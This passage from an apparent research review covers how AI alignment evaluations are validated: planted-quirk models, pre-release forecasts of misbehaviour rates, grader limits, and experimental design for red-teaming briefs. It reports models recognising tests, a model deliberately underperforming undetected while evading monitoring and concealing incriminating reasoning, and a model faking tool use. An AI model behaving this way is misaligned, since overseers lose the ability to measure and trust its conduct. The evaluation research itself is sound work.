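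In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters when the behaviour stays the same. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. For each quirk, they tuned seven training methods so that the models showed it about equally often. Four interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, still revealed the quirk much more easily in some models than in others.

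One of those tools is an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on models trained directly and 16.3% of the time on models that had picked up the quirk by imitating another model's answers. Diluting the training data did not reliably make the quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons, it lowered the oracle's accuracy substantially in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found that dilution helped, but given these results, evaluators can't count on it as a general remedy.

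Szablewski and colleagues also tried mixing the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how an accidental behaviour would arise. These models were often among the hardest to interpret. This supports the worry that models with quirks planted in the standard way make interpretability tools look better than they are, though the models tested had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were much simpler than deception.

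Planting a behaviour can also make it artificially hard to find, because the training can damage the rest of the model, and a tool can look worse on a damaged model than it would on an undamaged one. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that in one published set of models, chat quality had dropped to 85.7% of the original model's, and the written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. Across 19 of the models from Szablewski's group, the logit lens, a simple interpretability tool, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). The 11 earlier projects that Wang and colleagues reviewed had all checked that the planted behaviour was there, but none had fully checked general chat quality.

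Planted models can therefore show that a method misses something that is definitely present, but they are weaker evidence of how often the method would catch a natural problem. A comparison of two methods on planted models is most convincing when the same method does better across several ways of planting the behaviour, and when the models otherwise still work normally. Methods that use only a model's replies avoid some of the problems with internal traces, but the text-completion result in AuditBench shows that the training method can help them too.

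### Rates observed after release

Evaluators who want to estimate how often a behaviour occurs in use can make a forecast before release and check it afterwards. OpenAI published the most thorough test of this idea in June 2026. Williams and colleagues simulate a deployment by taking real conversations with an older model, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. A grader built on GPT-5 then marks the replies that show a given misbehaviour, and the share it marks is the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real traffic.

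For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour and compared the forecasts with about 700,000 real conversations. They also made two rival forecasts. The first was that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model, GPT-5.2. The second, which covered only nine categories, used a formula fitted to earlier models to convert failure rates on the challenging prompts into expected rates in real traffic.

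The researchers publicly registered their forecasts and tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they improved the simulation, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. They did not look at the real rates until the next day, so they made the revised forecasts without knowing the outcome, though not entirely before the release. After seeing the outcome, they found two mistakes in the rival forecasts, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. They had miscalculated the challenging-prompts forecast, and they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies when it was 267.7.

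The registered score for a forecast p, when K of N real replies show the misbehaviour, is −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N. Lower is better, because the score is higher when the real count would be more surprising if the forecast were right. The table shows, for each rival, the number of categories in which the simulation scored better. The p-value is the chance of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if the simulation were no better.

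| Version of the analysis | Against the previous model's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After correcting the mistakes | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

So the simulation did not beat the simple assumption that nothing would change. It probably did beat the challenging prompts, but Williams and colleagues say this result no longer counts as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the data.

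The comparison with the previous model's rates is a narrower test than its 20 categories suggest, because the score gives the most weight to a few common misbehaviours. For lying about tools, the simulation forecast 198 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 207, while the previous model's rate was 65. For fabricated facts, the simulation forecast 127 and the real rate was 322, so the previous model's rate of 268 was much closer. These two results nearly cancel out, and leaving out fabricated facts alone would make the simulation more accurate on average than the previous model's rates.

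The simulation does better when the forecasts are scored in other ways. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times across several releases, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7. The simulation also came closer than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but in only three of the nine steadier categories. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most for release decisions. But scoring only the categories that changed guarantees that a forecast of "no change" will be wrong, and nobody can select those categories before release.

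The simulation also correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in how often models produced disallowed content over three releases, compared with seven for the challenging prompts. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where those prompts had produced no recorded failures from any model and so could not show a change.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with what it had actually done. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, such as tools that behaved differently. With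 a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

### Whether the simulation looked like a test

A forecast can also be wrong because the model behaves well when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 a mixture of conversations and asked them which came from evaluations. The copies labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in six groups of conventional tests. The giveaways were often simple, such as exam-style questions.

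The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone would grade or oversee it. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones, compared with 62% in a set of tests for scheming and 76% in a set for reward hacking. This is good evidence that the simulation removes an important source of error, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, since a poor grader can still misjudge a perfectly realistic conversation.

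### The same method with public data

Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better in a category, compared with 50% for guessing.

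A companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), extended the test to five OpenAI models. Nearly all the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is loose but still useful when the rates range from a few cases per million to several per hundred. Errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work, than for other categories. People now use AI agents for much more than they did in 2023, so old chat data will probably become less useful as a reference.

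### What production rates miss

Production rates come closest to the truth about everyday behaviour, but they also depend on a grader. In the OpenAI study, the same grader marked the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half of all fabricated facts in both, the forecast and the production rate will both be half the true figure, and the forecast will look perfect. The study is therefore a good test of whether the simulation reproduces real conversations, but not of the grader. To compare two graders, evaluators would need experts to judge real replies.

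Rare behaviours also go unmeasured. OpenAI says the method can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and some of the most serious failures may be rarer than that.

Concealed behaviour is a harder problem because the grader for misalignment categories reads the model's private reasoning, which works only if that reasoning is honest. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it deliberately underperformed on tests without being detected. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." In that case, a low production rate would show only that the grader detected little misalignment, not that little occurred.

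Conventional tests don't fill the gap. Apollo, an outside evaluator quoted in the same article, said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

A production rate is also specific to a particular product and period. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, software built on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files. Rates for a single model often changed more from week to week than they did between one model and the next. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly point out that safety depends on the surrounding software. The same model can be risky in a hospital system that passes a doctor's question straight to it, but safe in one that first makes it ask about current medicines.

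### Models already known to differ

Evaluators who don't know a model's true rate may still know that one model is worse than another, and a sound method should rank them correctly. Gupta and colleagues used this idea to compare testers for Bloom by how well each separated a deliberately odd model from its ordinary version. Sheahan and Carroll ranked their models in each category by production rate, then checked whether WildChat gave the same ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.57, clearly better than chance but far from perfect.

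Evaluators need evidence of the difference that doesn't come from the methods they are comparing. For example, OpenAI tests resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, with a fixed set of attacks written to defeat its earlier models. A method built on these attacks would rank the newer model as safer, but that would be weak evidence that the method works, because the choice of attacks already favoured that ranking.

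Ranking models correctly is also a fairly weak test of a method. A method that reports ten times the true rate for every model will still put them all in the right order. If the known difference between two models is very large, a poor method may rank them correctly as easily as a good one, so evaluators learn more from pairs that differ slightly.

### Agreement among methods

When no better reference exists, evaluators can check whether different methods agree. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI model judge how 15 models from four companies replied to WildChat prompts, then compared the resulting ranking of models with published results from Petri. For the 11 models in both, the rank correlation was 0.973, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

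This agreement is surprisingly close, because the methods are meant to measure different things. Petri uses invented, multi-turn scenarios about dangers such as deception and resistance to oversight. WildChat consists mostly of short, everyday chats, and 3% of the sampled chats are just a greeting. Perhaps everyday lapses predict dangerous ones. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that both scores mostly reflect general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions or avoids making things up. If newer models tend to do better on both, that alone would produce a high correlation. The agreement would then be poor evidence that either method measures the dangerous behaviours.

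Shared judges can create false agreement too. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. They repeated the ranking with a different judge, o3, and only five of 105 pairs changed places. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share that preference, so a judge from another company would have been a better check. Agreement is most informative when the methods have different weaknesses, for example when human experts reading full transcripts agree with an automated check of which files an agent deleted.

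### A procedure for choosing the outcome

1. **Write down the decision and the estimand.** "Should we give red-teamers worked examples?" is a decision. The estimand might be the number of distinct, real failures that a team finds in 40 hours, or the share of ordinary conversations in which the model misbehaves.

2. **Match the outcome to the goal.** For discovery, count distinct failures that reviewers have confirmed without knowing which method found them, and record the cost and the false alarms. For estimation, measure how many times too high or too low each method's rate is, and whether it gets the direction of changes right.

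3. **Pick a reference standard that doesn't favour either method.** Don't check a judge only against labels from a model in the same family, or test a text-completion tool only on models trained with documents. If every affordable reference has a serious weakness, use two with different weaknesses and decide beforehand which one counts if they conflict.

4. **Include a simple rival.** Last year's rate, chat without tools or the current rubric will often do. Without the previous model's rates for comparison, the OpenAI forecasts would have looked considerably more impressive.

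5. **Fix the score, the categories and the analysis before anyone sees the results.** Check whether one common category could decide the average. If someone finds a mistake later, publish the result before and after the correction.

6. **If there is no usable reference standard, run a sensitivity study and label it as one.** It can show that a choice is too small to worry about, or that published scores need a wider margin of error. It gives no grounds for calling the method with the higher number more accurate.

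## Designing the comparison: units, allocation, sample size and protection of the host evaluation

Once evaluators have chosen an outcome, they have to decide who or what will use each method, how large the comparison should be, and how to keep it from spoiling the host evaluation. Suppose a developer has hired 60 contract testers to red-team a chat model before its release, and each will make 20 attempts. The usual brief lists the behaviours the model should refuse. Someone on the team thinks testers would find more failures if the brief also contained worked examples of successful attacks, and the developer agrees to compare the two briefs.

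### Turning the hunch into a question

Clinical researchers often define a trial's question by its population, intervention, comparator and outcome. In an embedded experiment, the intervention is a method of evaluation. For example, the population might be contract testers who each make 20 attempts to elicit failures from a chat model before its release. The intervention is a brief with worked examples, the comparator is the usual brief, and the outcome is the share of attempts that reviewers confirm as real failures. The result may not hold for specialists who spend two weeks on one model.

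Even with all four parts in place, the team has to specify the estimand, the exact quantity it wants to estimate, because the same data can give different success rates depending on how they are weighted. Suppose one tester makes 60 attempts and succeeds 30 times, while two others make ten attempts each and succeed once each. The success rate is 40% if every attempt counts equally and 23% if every tester counts equally. Giving every tester exactly 20 attempts makes the two rates equal.

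Some testers will also skip the worked examples. The team could estimate the effect of being given the new brief or the effect of reading it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes the effect of assignment the main analysis and treats the effect among people who complied as a check. Zahra, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) did the same in *SWAT 119*, which tested whether a thank-you card makes trial participants more likely to return a questionnaire. Of the 292 people in the card group, 42 never got the first card, mostly because a lockdown had closed the office. They were still counted in the card group, where 67.8% returned the six-month questionnaire, compared with 67.2% in the other group. A developer deciding what to send next year's testers also wants the effect of assignment, because some of those testers will skip the examples too.

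Two testers may find the same failure, so adding up their individual counts would overstate the number of distinct failures. The team can instead count the distinct failures in each group, then reshuffle the 60 testers into two random groups several thousand times to see how often chance alone produces as large a gap between the groups' counts.

Writing the concluding sentence in advance, with blanks for the numbers, helps because a team that can't agree on the wording hasn't yet agreed on the question. In the example, the sentence would read: "Among these testers, giving the brief with worked examples changed the share of confirmed failures by __ points (interval __ to __), compared with the usual brief."

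### When to randomize, and when both methods can have every case

Treweek, Bevan and colleagues (2018), in *Trial Forge Guidance 1*, write that the need for randomization depends on the question. A team should interview testers to find out why they ignore parts of a brief, but should normally assign briefs at random to measure how much difference a brief makes. Treweek and colleagues allow for other arrangements, such as using the old method first and the new one afterwards, but warn that these usually weaken confidence in the result. A before-and-after comparison would be especially weak in an alignment evaluation, because by the time testers switch to the new method, they have had practice and the developer may have replaced the model with a newer version.

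Evaluators can usually apply every method to every stored output, which is called a crossed design, instead of dividing the outputs between methods. In the earlier example, two rubrics flag 60 and 30 of the same 1,000 transcripts. If evaluators applied each rubric to a different random half of the transcripts, they would expect a gap of 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 5.6. If they applied both rubrics to every transcript, the gap would still be 3 points, but the interval would run from about 1.9 to 4.1. They would need nearly 6,000 transcripts to get an interval that narrow by splitting them. The crossed design is more precise because neither rubric can get an easier set of transcripts by luck. It also shows exactly which transcripts the rubrics disagree about.

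A crossed design requires that using one method does not affect the result of the other. A language-model judge meets this condition if evaluators start a new session for each score, but not if they put both rubrics in one prompt. A human grader who has already scored a transcript will remember it, and may try to make the second score consistent with the first.

Human testers change even more, since they learn what works on the model and get tired. Evaluators can still have each tester use both briefs, with a random half of the testers starting on each one. This design, called a crossover, suits methods whose effects wear off, but the effect of worked examples probably lasts. Suppose the examples raise the success rate by 8 points and testers remember them perfectly. The two groups would differ by 8 points in the first half of the exercise and not at all in the second, when everyone has seen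 the examples. Averaged over both halves, the crossover would report a difference of 4 points, which is half the true effect.

An auditing agent that keeps notes between tasks has the same problem. An agent without notes still can't work from stored conversations, because each of its questions depends on the target model's last answer, so evaluators have to run it afresh with each method. But if they can restart it from a blank state, they can run both methods on every target model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with their 56 planted-behaviour models.

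| Choice to compare | Unit | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Two rubrics for a language-model judge | Transcript | Crossed, with a new session for each scoring |
| Two harness settings | Test item | Crossed |
| Two rubrics for human graders | Grader | Randomized, or a crossover with a random order and a gap between readings |
| Two briefs for human testers | Tester, or team if testers talk to each other | Randomized |
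| Two tools for an auditing agent | Run | New runs with both tools on every target model, in random order if the agent keeps notes |

### Allocating the testers

Random assignment balances the two groups on average, but a single draw can put most of the good testers in one group. Blocking reduces this risk. The developer could first have all 60 testers attack an older model for an hour, rank them by score, and then randomize separately among the stronger and the weaker testers. It has to collect these scores before anyone gets a brief, because the brief could affect them. Adjusting for the scores in the analysis also removes some of the noise caused by differences in skill.

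Blocking on a crude category may not be enough to balance the groups. In their infographic experiment, Arundel and colleagues balanced hospital sites on whether they expected more or fewer eligible patients per month than the median site. One group still averaged 13.8 expected patients per site and the other 8.2, and one site expected 100. Red-teaming could have the same problem if a few testers are far better than the rest. Pairing testers with similar warm-up scores and randomizing within each pair would deal with this better than splitting them at the median.

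The person who enrols testers shouldn't be able to predict the next assignment, because she may then steer a promising tester towards the brief she prefers. For the thank-you cards, a statistician who had no part in mailing them produced the list, using blocks of randomly varying size so that nobody could predict the next assignment. With 60 testers hired in advance, the developer can randomize them all at once and keep the random seed.

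If the host evaluation compares two models, the developer should also balance the briefs within each model. Suppose worked examples raise the success rate by 6 percentage points, and 20 of the 30 testers on model A have them but 10 of the 30 on model B do. Model A will look 2 points worse than B even if the two are equally safe. Zahra and colleagues guarded against this by randomizing separately within each treatment group of the host trial and adjusting for treatment in the analysis.

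### Who should know which method is in use

Testers know what is in their own brief, but they don't have to know how the other one differs. Arundel, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and solutions to the implementation of studies within a trial*, describe two ways that knowing about a comparison can distort it. People may behave differently because they know they are in a study (the Hawthorne effect), and people who learn that others got something better may lose heart and try less (resentful demoralisation). A tester who hears that colleagues have a list of successful attacks could easily conclude that his own efforts are pointless.

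The reviewers who confirm failures should not know which brief a tester had. Attacks that imitate the worked examples may reveal the brief, so the developer should ask reviewers to guess it for a sample of transcripts. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. The guidelines for randomized trials in AI evaluation also call for randomizing the order of outputs and using graders who have no other role in the study.

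The two briefs should otherwise be as similar as possible. If the one with examples also comes in a better interface, or with an extra paid hour for reading, the experiment can't separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of the examples. That may not matter to a developer who would always provide them together, but the write-up then has to describe the whole package.

### How many testers the comparison needs

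Twenty attempts by one tester provide less information than 20 attempts by 20 testers, because a skilled tester will tend to succeed repeatedly. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike attempts by the same tester are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than attempts by different testers, and 1 if each tester always succeeds or always fails. When every tester makes m attempts, the design effect, which is the factor by which clustering inflates the sample a study needs, is

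1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.05 and each tester makes 20 attempts, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The 30 testers on each brief make 600 attempts, which provide about as much information as 308 independent attempts (600 / 1.95).

The smallest difference that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the usual success rate and n is the number of independent attempts per group. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the briefs are equally good, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. If p is 15% and n is 308, the answer is about 8 percentage points. A more exact calculation gives nearly 9 points for an increase and 7 for a decrease. The developer can therefore expect to notice if worked examples raise the success rate from 15% to 24%, but could easily miss an increase to 20%.

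Real differences between methods may well be smaller. To detect the difference between 18.7% and 15.1%, two rates from published red-teaming research, the developer would need about 1,700 independent attempts per brief. At 20 attempts per tester, that takes about 165 testers per brief, or 330 in all, five and a half times its current team.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed ρ:

| ρ | Design effect | Independent attempts per brief, from 600 | Smallest detectable difference | Testers per brief to detect 18.7% against 15.1% |
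|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 504 | 6 points | 101 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 308 | 8 points | 165 |
| 0.10 | 2.90 | 207 | 10 points | 246 |
| 0.29 | 6.51 | 92 | 15 points | 552 |

The last row uses the correlation that Arundel and colleagues found among patients at the same site in their infographic study. The correlation for testers could be much lower, but the study illustrates how much clustering can reduce the effective sample size. Sites had 38 patients on average. If they had all been the same size, the design effect would have been about 12, but their sizes varied widely, and the formula that allows for this gives about 25. The 1,068 eligible patients therefore provided only as much information as 43 to 89 independently randomized ones. With a sample that small, the study could reliably have detected only a very large effect, such as a rise in recruitment from 60% to at least 85%.

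A red team would lose precision in the same way if testers could make as many attempts as they liked. With an average of 20 attempts per tester and a standard deviation of 20, the design effect in the example would rise from 1.95 to 2.95.

When testers are the bottleneck, asking each of them for more attempts soon stops helping. At a ρ of 0.05, even an unlimited number of attempts by one tester gives no more information than 20 independent attempts. Sixty testers making 10 attempts each give the equivalent of about 414 independent attempts, slightly more than the 407 or so from 30 testers making 40 each, with half as many attempts in total.

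A crossover would be more sensitive, because each tester's skill cancels out. If all 60 testers made ten attempts with each brief, the smallest detectable difference would fall to about 5.6 points, assuming that nothing carried over from the first brief to the second and that the briefs affected everyone similarly. Worked examples do carry over, but a crossover could suit a comparison of two layouts for the form testers use to record their attempts.

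The guidelines for AI trials set the threshold for new causal claims at p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, on the grounds that false alarms do particular damage in a young field. At that threshold, the study with its 60 testers could reliably detect only differences of about 10.5 points or more, and detecting a difference between 18.7% and 15.1% would take about 280 testers per brief. The stricter threshold seems right for a developer that wants to announce a general finding. It is probably too strict for choosing next year's brief when both cost the same, because picking the slightly worse one does little harm.

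### Pooling several small exercises

A developer is unlikely to hire 270 extra testers to settle a question about briefs. In clinical research, the host trial similarly limits the size of a SWAT, so Treweek and colleagues expect individual SWATs to be too small and design them for later pooling. If six exercises of 60 testers each ran the same comparison, together they would have about an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 18.7% and 15.1%, assuming the examples help equally in every exercise. If the true effect varied between exercises with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the same chance of detection would require about eight exercises.

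Pooling only works if the exercises use the same two briefs and count failures the same way, so the organisations have to agree on both before they start. A single developer can also plan to pool its own results by repeating the comparison on each model it releases.

Bayesian analysis lets a team use earlier results without waiting for a full set. It combines a prior, which represents what earlier evidence suggests, with new data to give the probability that a method helps. *The use of Bayesian methods for the analysis of Studies Within A Trial* (Cro, He and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed two small studies of whether an information video helps to recruit people to a trial. The original analysis of the first study, with 196 patients, had found no significant difference. The reanalysis gave an 86% probability that the video helped, which is more useful to a team making a decision. In the second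 study, with 101 people, the probability was 0.05% from the new data alone and 12% with the earlier studies as the prior.

They describe 12% as still very small, but it is 240 times the figure without the prior. The first video was for breast cancer patients and the second was for parents of young children, so a reader might reasonably doubt that the first video's results are a good guide to the second's. The same doubt applies when an evaluator uses last year's red-teaming results as a prior for a new model, so the evaluator should report the answer both with and without the prior.

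### When testers talk to each other

If testers share an office or a chat channel, the worked examples will soon reach people with the usual brief, and the measured difference will be too small. One remedy is to randomize whole teams, so that people who talk to each other have the same brief. Arundel, Clark and colleagues suggest this kind of cluster randomization for trials in which participants may meet.

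This remedy makes small differences much harder to detect. Suppose the 60 testers work in six teams of ten, and attempts by different members of a team have a correlation of 0.01 because teammates pick up each other's ideas. Each attempt shares a tester with 19 others and a team with 180 more, so the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 + 180 × 0.01 = 3.75. The smallest detectable difference rises from 8 points to about 11. Having only three teams per brief also gives very little information about how much teams differ, and allowing for that raises the smallest detectable difference to about 15 points.

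Standard analyses can overlook this last problem. Arundel and colleagues note that these analyses tend to produce false positives when there are fewer than about 30 to 40 clusters. When a peer reviewer prompted them to try a method that corrects for having few clusters, the odds ratio for their infographic moved from 0.61 to 0.75, closer to the value of 1 that means no effect.

Randomizing whole groups can also introduce new differences, since hospital sites, like teams, have their own habits. For a short exercise with contractors who work from home, randomizing individuals is usually better, with the testers on each brief in a separate chat channel and everyone asked afterwards whether they saw the other brief. A little leakage does less harm than losing most of the sample. If a tenth of the testers on the usual brief see the examples, an effect of 8 points shrinks to about 7.2.

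Testers may also use AI to write attacks, and their examples may then be much the same whichever brief they have. The developer can forbid AI use or allow it for everyone, but should record who uses it.

### Testing two choices at once

A factorial design varies two or more choices in all combinations. The developer could compare the briefs and also test whether testers do better with one long session or two short ones, which makes four groups of 15 testers. It would then compare the 30 testers who had examples with the 30 who didn't, and the 30 who had one long session with the 30 who had two short ones. Because each comparison uses all 60 testers, it is almost as precise as if the developer had tested only that choice. The BEEP disease-prevention trial used a two-by-two design to compare ways of keeping in touch with its participants, with an interim analysis to help choose which ones to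 use for the rest of the trial.

The developer might also ask whether worked examples help more in short sessions than in long ones. This is called an interaction, and it is much harder to measure because it requires comparing two differences, each based on half of the testers. In the example, the experiment could reliably detect only an interaction of at least about 16 points, and detecting one of 8 points would require four times as many testers. A large unexpected interaction would also make the two simple comparisons misleading, so factorial designs work best for choices that are unlikely to affect each other.

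### Keeping the host's result intact

The host evaluation is meant to inform a decision about the model, so the developer has to choose in advance which data will produce the official result. One option is to keep a standard arm and calculate the headline attack success rate only from testers with the usual brief. This keeps the rate comparable with last year's but makes it less precise. A rate of 15% would have a margin of error of about ±2.8 percentage points with all 60 testers on the usual brief, and about ±4.0 points with 30.

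An unequal split reduces the loss of precision in the official rate. If 45 testers get the usual brief and 15 get the new one, the official rate's margin of error is about 3.3 points, but the smallest difference the experiment can detect rises from 8 points with an equal split to a little over 9. This is a good compromise when the official rate matters most. If there is money for extra testers, the developer can keep 60 on the usual brief and give the new one only to the extra testers. To keep the comparison fair, it should hire everyone together and then assign the briefs at random.

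The other option is a pooled estimate, in which the official rate combines both groups with weights fixed in advance. All 60 testers then contribute, but the rate no longer reflects the usual brief alone. If the usual brief yields 15% and the new one 23%, the pooled rate with equal weights is 19%, and anyone comparing it with last year's 15% will think the model has got worse. Pooling therefore suits a first evaluation better, when there is no earlier rate to match.

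Without a written rule, a developer could look at both results and publish the lower one. The rule should also cover changes during the exercise. The guidelines for AI trials prohibit switching metrics midway, but if a switch is unavoidable, they require researchers to report the results under both metrics.

The developer should count every failure towards the evaluation's findings, whichever brief the tester had. Dangerous failures need fixing and should reach the safety team the same day. If one brief turns out to be much worse, a stopping rule limits how many failures the evaluation misses. For instance, someone outside the testing team could compare the groups after ten attempts each, and move everyone to the better brief if one group has fewer than a third as many confirmed failures as the other. Attempts made after the switch would still count towards the evaluation but not the experiment.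 The developer can also reserve a few days at the end for all testers to work with both briefs.

Arundel, Clark and colleagues suggest delaying a SWAT until the main work of the host trial is running steadily. In an AI evaluation, that would mean waiting until a pilot has shown that the logging and model access work. Both groups should then attack the same version of the model on the same days. If the developer has to update the model, it should do so for both groups at once and record when.

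### What the testers are owed

*Trial Forge Guidance 5* (Bruhn, Treweek and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance on the ethics of randomized SWATs, based on a review of such studies and three meetings with representatives of eight groups involved in trials. It presents 14 ethical considerations as questions for a research team to answer, from the choice of the SWAT team to the communication of results. Bruhn and colleagues found that people generally regard SWATs as low-risk and undemanding for participants, but that researchers, sponsors and ethics committees apply different standards, and that the UK and Ireland have different requirements for consent.

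Researchers often don't tell patients about a SWAT. Treweek and colleagues argue that individual consent is usually unnecessary because the risk is low, and that asking for it may do harm by confusing people about what they are agreeing to. Zahra and colleagues did not tell participants about the experiment with thank-you cards, and an ethics committee approved it. Rules for staff can be looser still. The UK's Health Research Authority decided that it didn't need to approve the test of a training workshop for recruiters described in the 2022 paper on challenges and solutions.

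Red-teamers resemble trial staff more than patients, but secrecy is harder to justify in their case. The developer pays them and may use their success rates to decide whom to rehire, so a tester who happened to get the worse brief could lose work. The briefs may also differ in how much violent or sexual material testers have to read.

Largent, Joffe and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials*, list conditions under which regulations let researchers go without consent. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, be impracticable if consent is required, and not violate participants' rights or welfare. An experiment on briefs will often meet the risk condition, but it would be hard to show that asking for consent is impracticable, since developers sign a contract with each tester anyway. The contract can say that instructions vary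 between testers for research purposes, that the developers will explain the details afterwards, and that they will keep records of the attempts. This doesn't reveal which brief might be better, so it should do little to bias the result.

Testers should also be able to keep their data out of the research without losing the job. Both groups should receive the same pay, and managers shouldn't use success rates from the experiment to judge individuals. If one method exposes testers to more disturbing material, the developer should ask for specific consent and offer an alternative. Afterwards, the developer can tell all the testers what it found and give them the better brief. The guidelines for AI trials similarly suggest giving the control group access to the AI system once the study ends.

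A company with a permanent pool of testers could ask for consent in stages. *Offer of a menu of different nicotine substitute products*, the protocol for a trial among people with HIV in Switzerland, describes such a scheme. Members of a long-running study consent to regular data collection and are also asked whether researchers may randomize them into future trials. Those later assigned to the new treatment are told about it and can refuse, while the control group is told nothing and continues as usual. Testers could agree once to take part in routine comparisons, and the company would ask again only before trying something unusual.

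### Why not simulate it?

A developer could avoid most of these difficulties by running the comparison outside the live evaluation, with a language model as the attacker, as Feffer and colleagues did. To match their 22,500 attacks with human testers making 20 attempts each, a developer would need 1,125 testers. A simulated attacker also has no memory of earlier briefs, and there is no need to obtain consent. The developer can repeat the experiment a month later and compare dozens of versions of a brief, whereas in a live exercise they could barely compare two.

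But a simulated attacker may not respond to a brief as hired testers do, especially those working to a deadline. The host evaluation also often tests a model that outside researchers can't yet use, with safeguards that differ from those of the released models used in a simulation. These differences could change which brief does better. For instance, a simulated attacker that reads every word may benefit from a long list of examples that a hurried contractor wouldn't finish reading.

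Simulation seems most useful as a first stage. It can narrow many versions down to one promising candidate, which the developer then compares with the usual brief in a live exercise. If the simulated and live results agree over several exercises, later questions may need only the simulation. If the host evaluation already uses an automated attacker, the developer can combine the two stages by running extra attacks on the unreleased model itself.

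### Trials of access to AI as hosts

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers randomized trials of how access to AI affects people. Those trials answer a different question from embedded experiments, but much of the paper's advice applies to both, including the parts on blocking, blinding and choosing a single primary outcome in advance. Its 33 guidelines draw on established practice in other fields, though nobody has yet tested whether following all of them produces better studies.

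A trial of access to AI can host an embedded experiment when the trial is part of an alignment evaluation, such as one that checks whether a model refuses to help novices plan dangerous laboratory work. The easiest experiment to embed compares two rubrics for grading the participants' plans, since independent graders can apply both after the trial ends.

Changing anything that participants see is riskier. Suppose clearer task instructions help people without AI more than people with it, because the model was already explaining the unclear parts. Access to the model might then raise the success rate by 10 percentage points with the old instructions but by only 4 with the new ones. If half of each group gets each version, the trial's overall estimate will be about 7 points, which isn't the effect under either set of instructions. A team that needs a result comparable with earlier trials should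 keep the old instructions for everyone in the main trial and test the new ones in a separate group.

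## Testing how red-teaming is instructed and scored

The best evidence on how instructions affect red-teaming comes from a November 2026 study by Feffer and colleagues, in which a language model carried out 45 versions of five real briefs. Attacks succeeded more often when the brief contained examples and less often when it defined the harm. Success also depended on which harm the brief named, and the study's design supports this result better than the other two.

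### How briefs differ

The review behind the experiment covers 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods. Its thirteen dimensions are the breadth of the subject, the length of the instructions, examples, definitions of harm, the expertise required, the target system and how testers access it, rules of conduct, the tester's role, the method of evaluation, the format for reporting results, limits on time or queries, whether testers all work at the same time, and incentives. Pay for human testers ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of professional work.

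Briefs for human red-teamers differ systematically from prompts for attacker models, so a finding about one may not apply to the other. Briefs often forbid certain actions, such as deleting data, whereas prompts often say that no legal or ethical limits apply. Reviewers usually judge people's attempts after the exercise, but many automated attackers receive a score after each attempt and adjust their next one. Some organisations withhold their instructions for fear of misuse, or mention red-teaming without describing the instructions, so the review may not represent private practice.

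### Five briefs and nine risks

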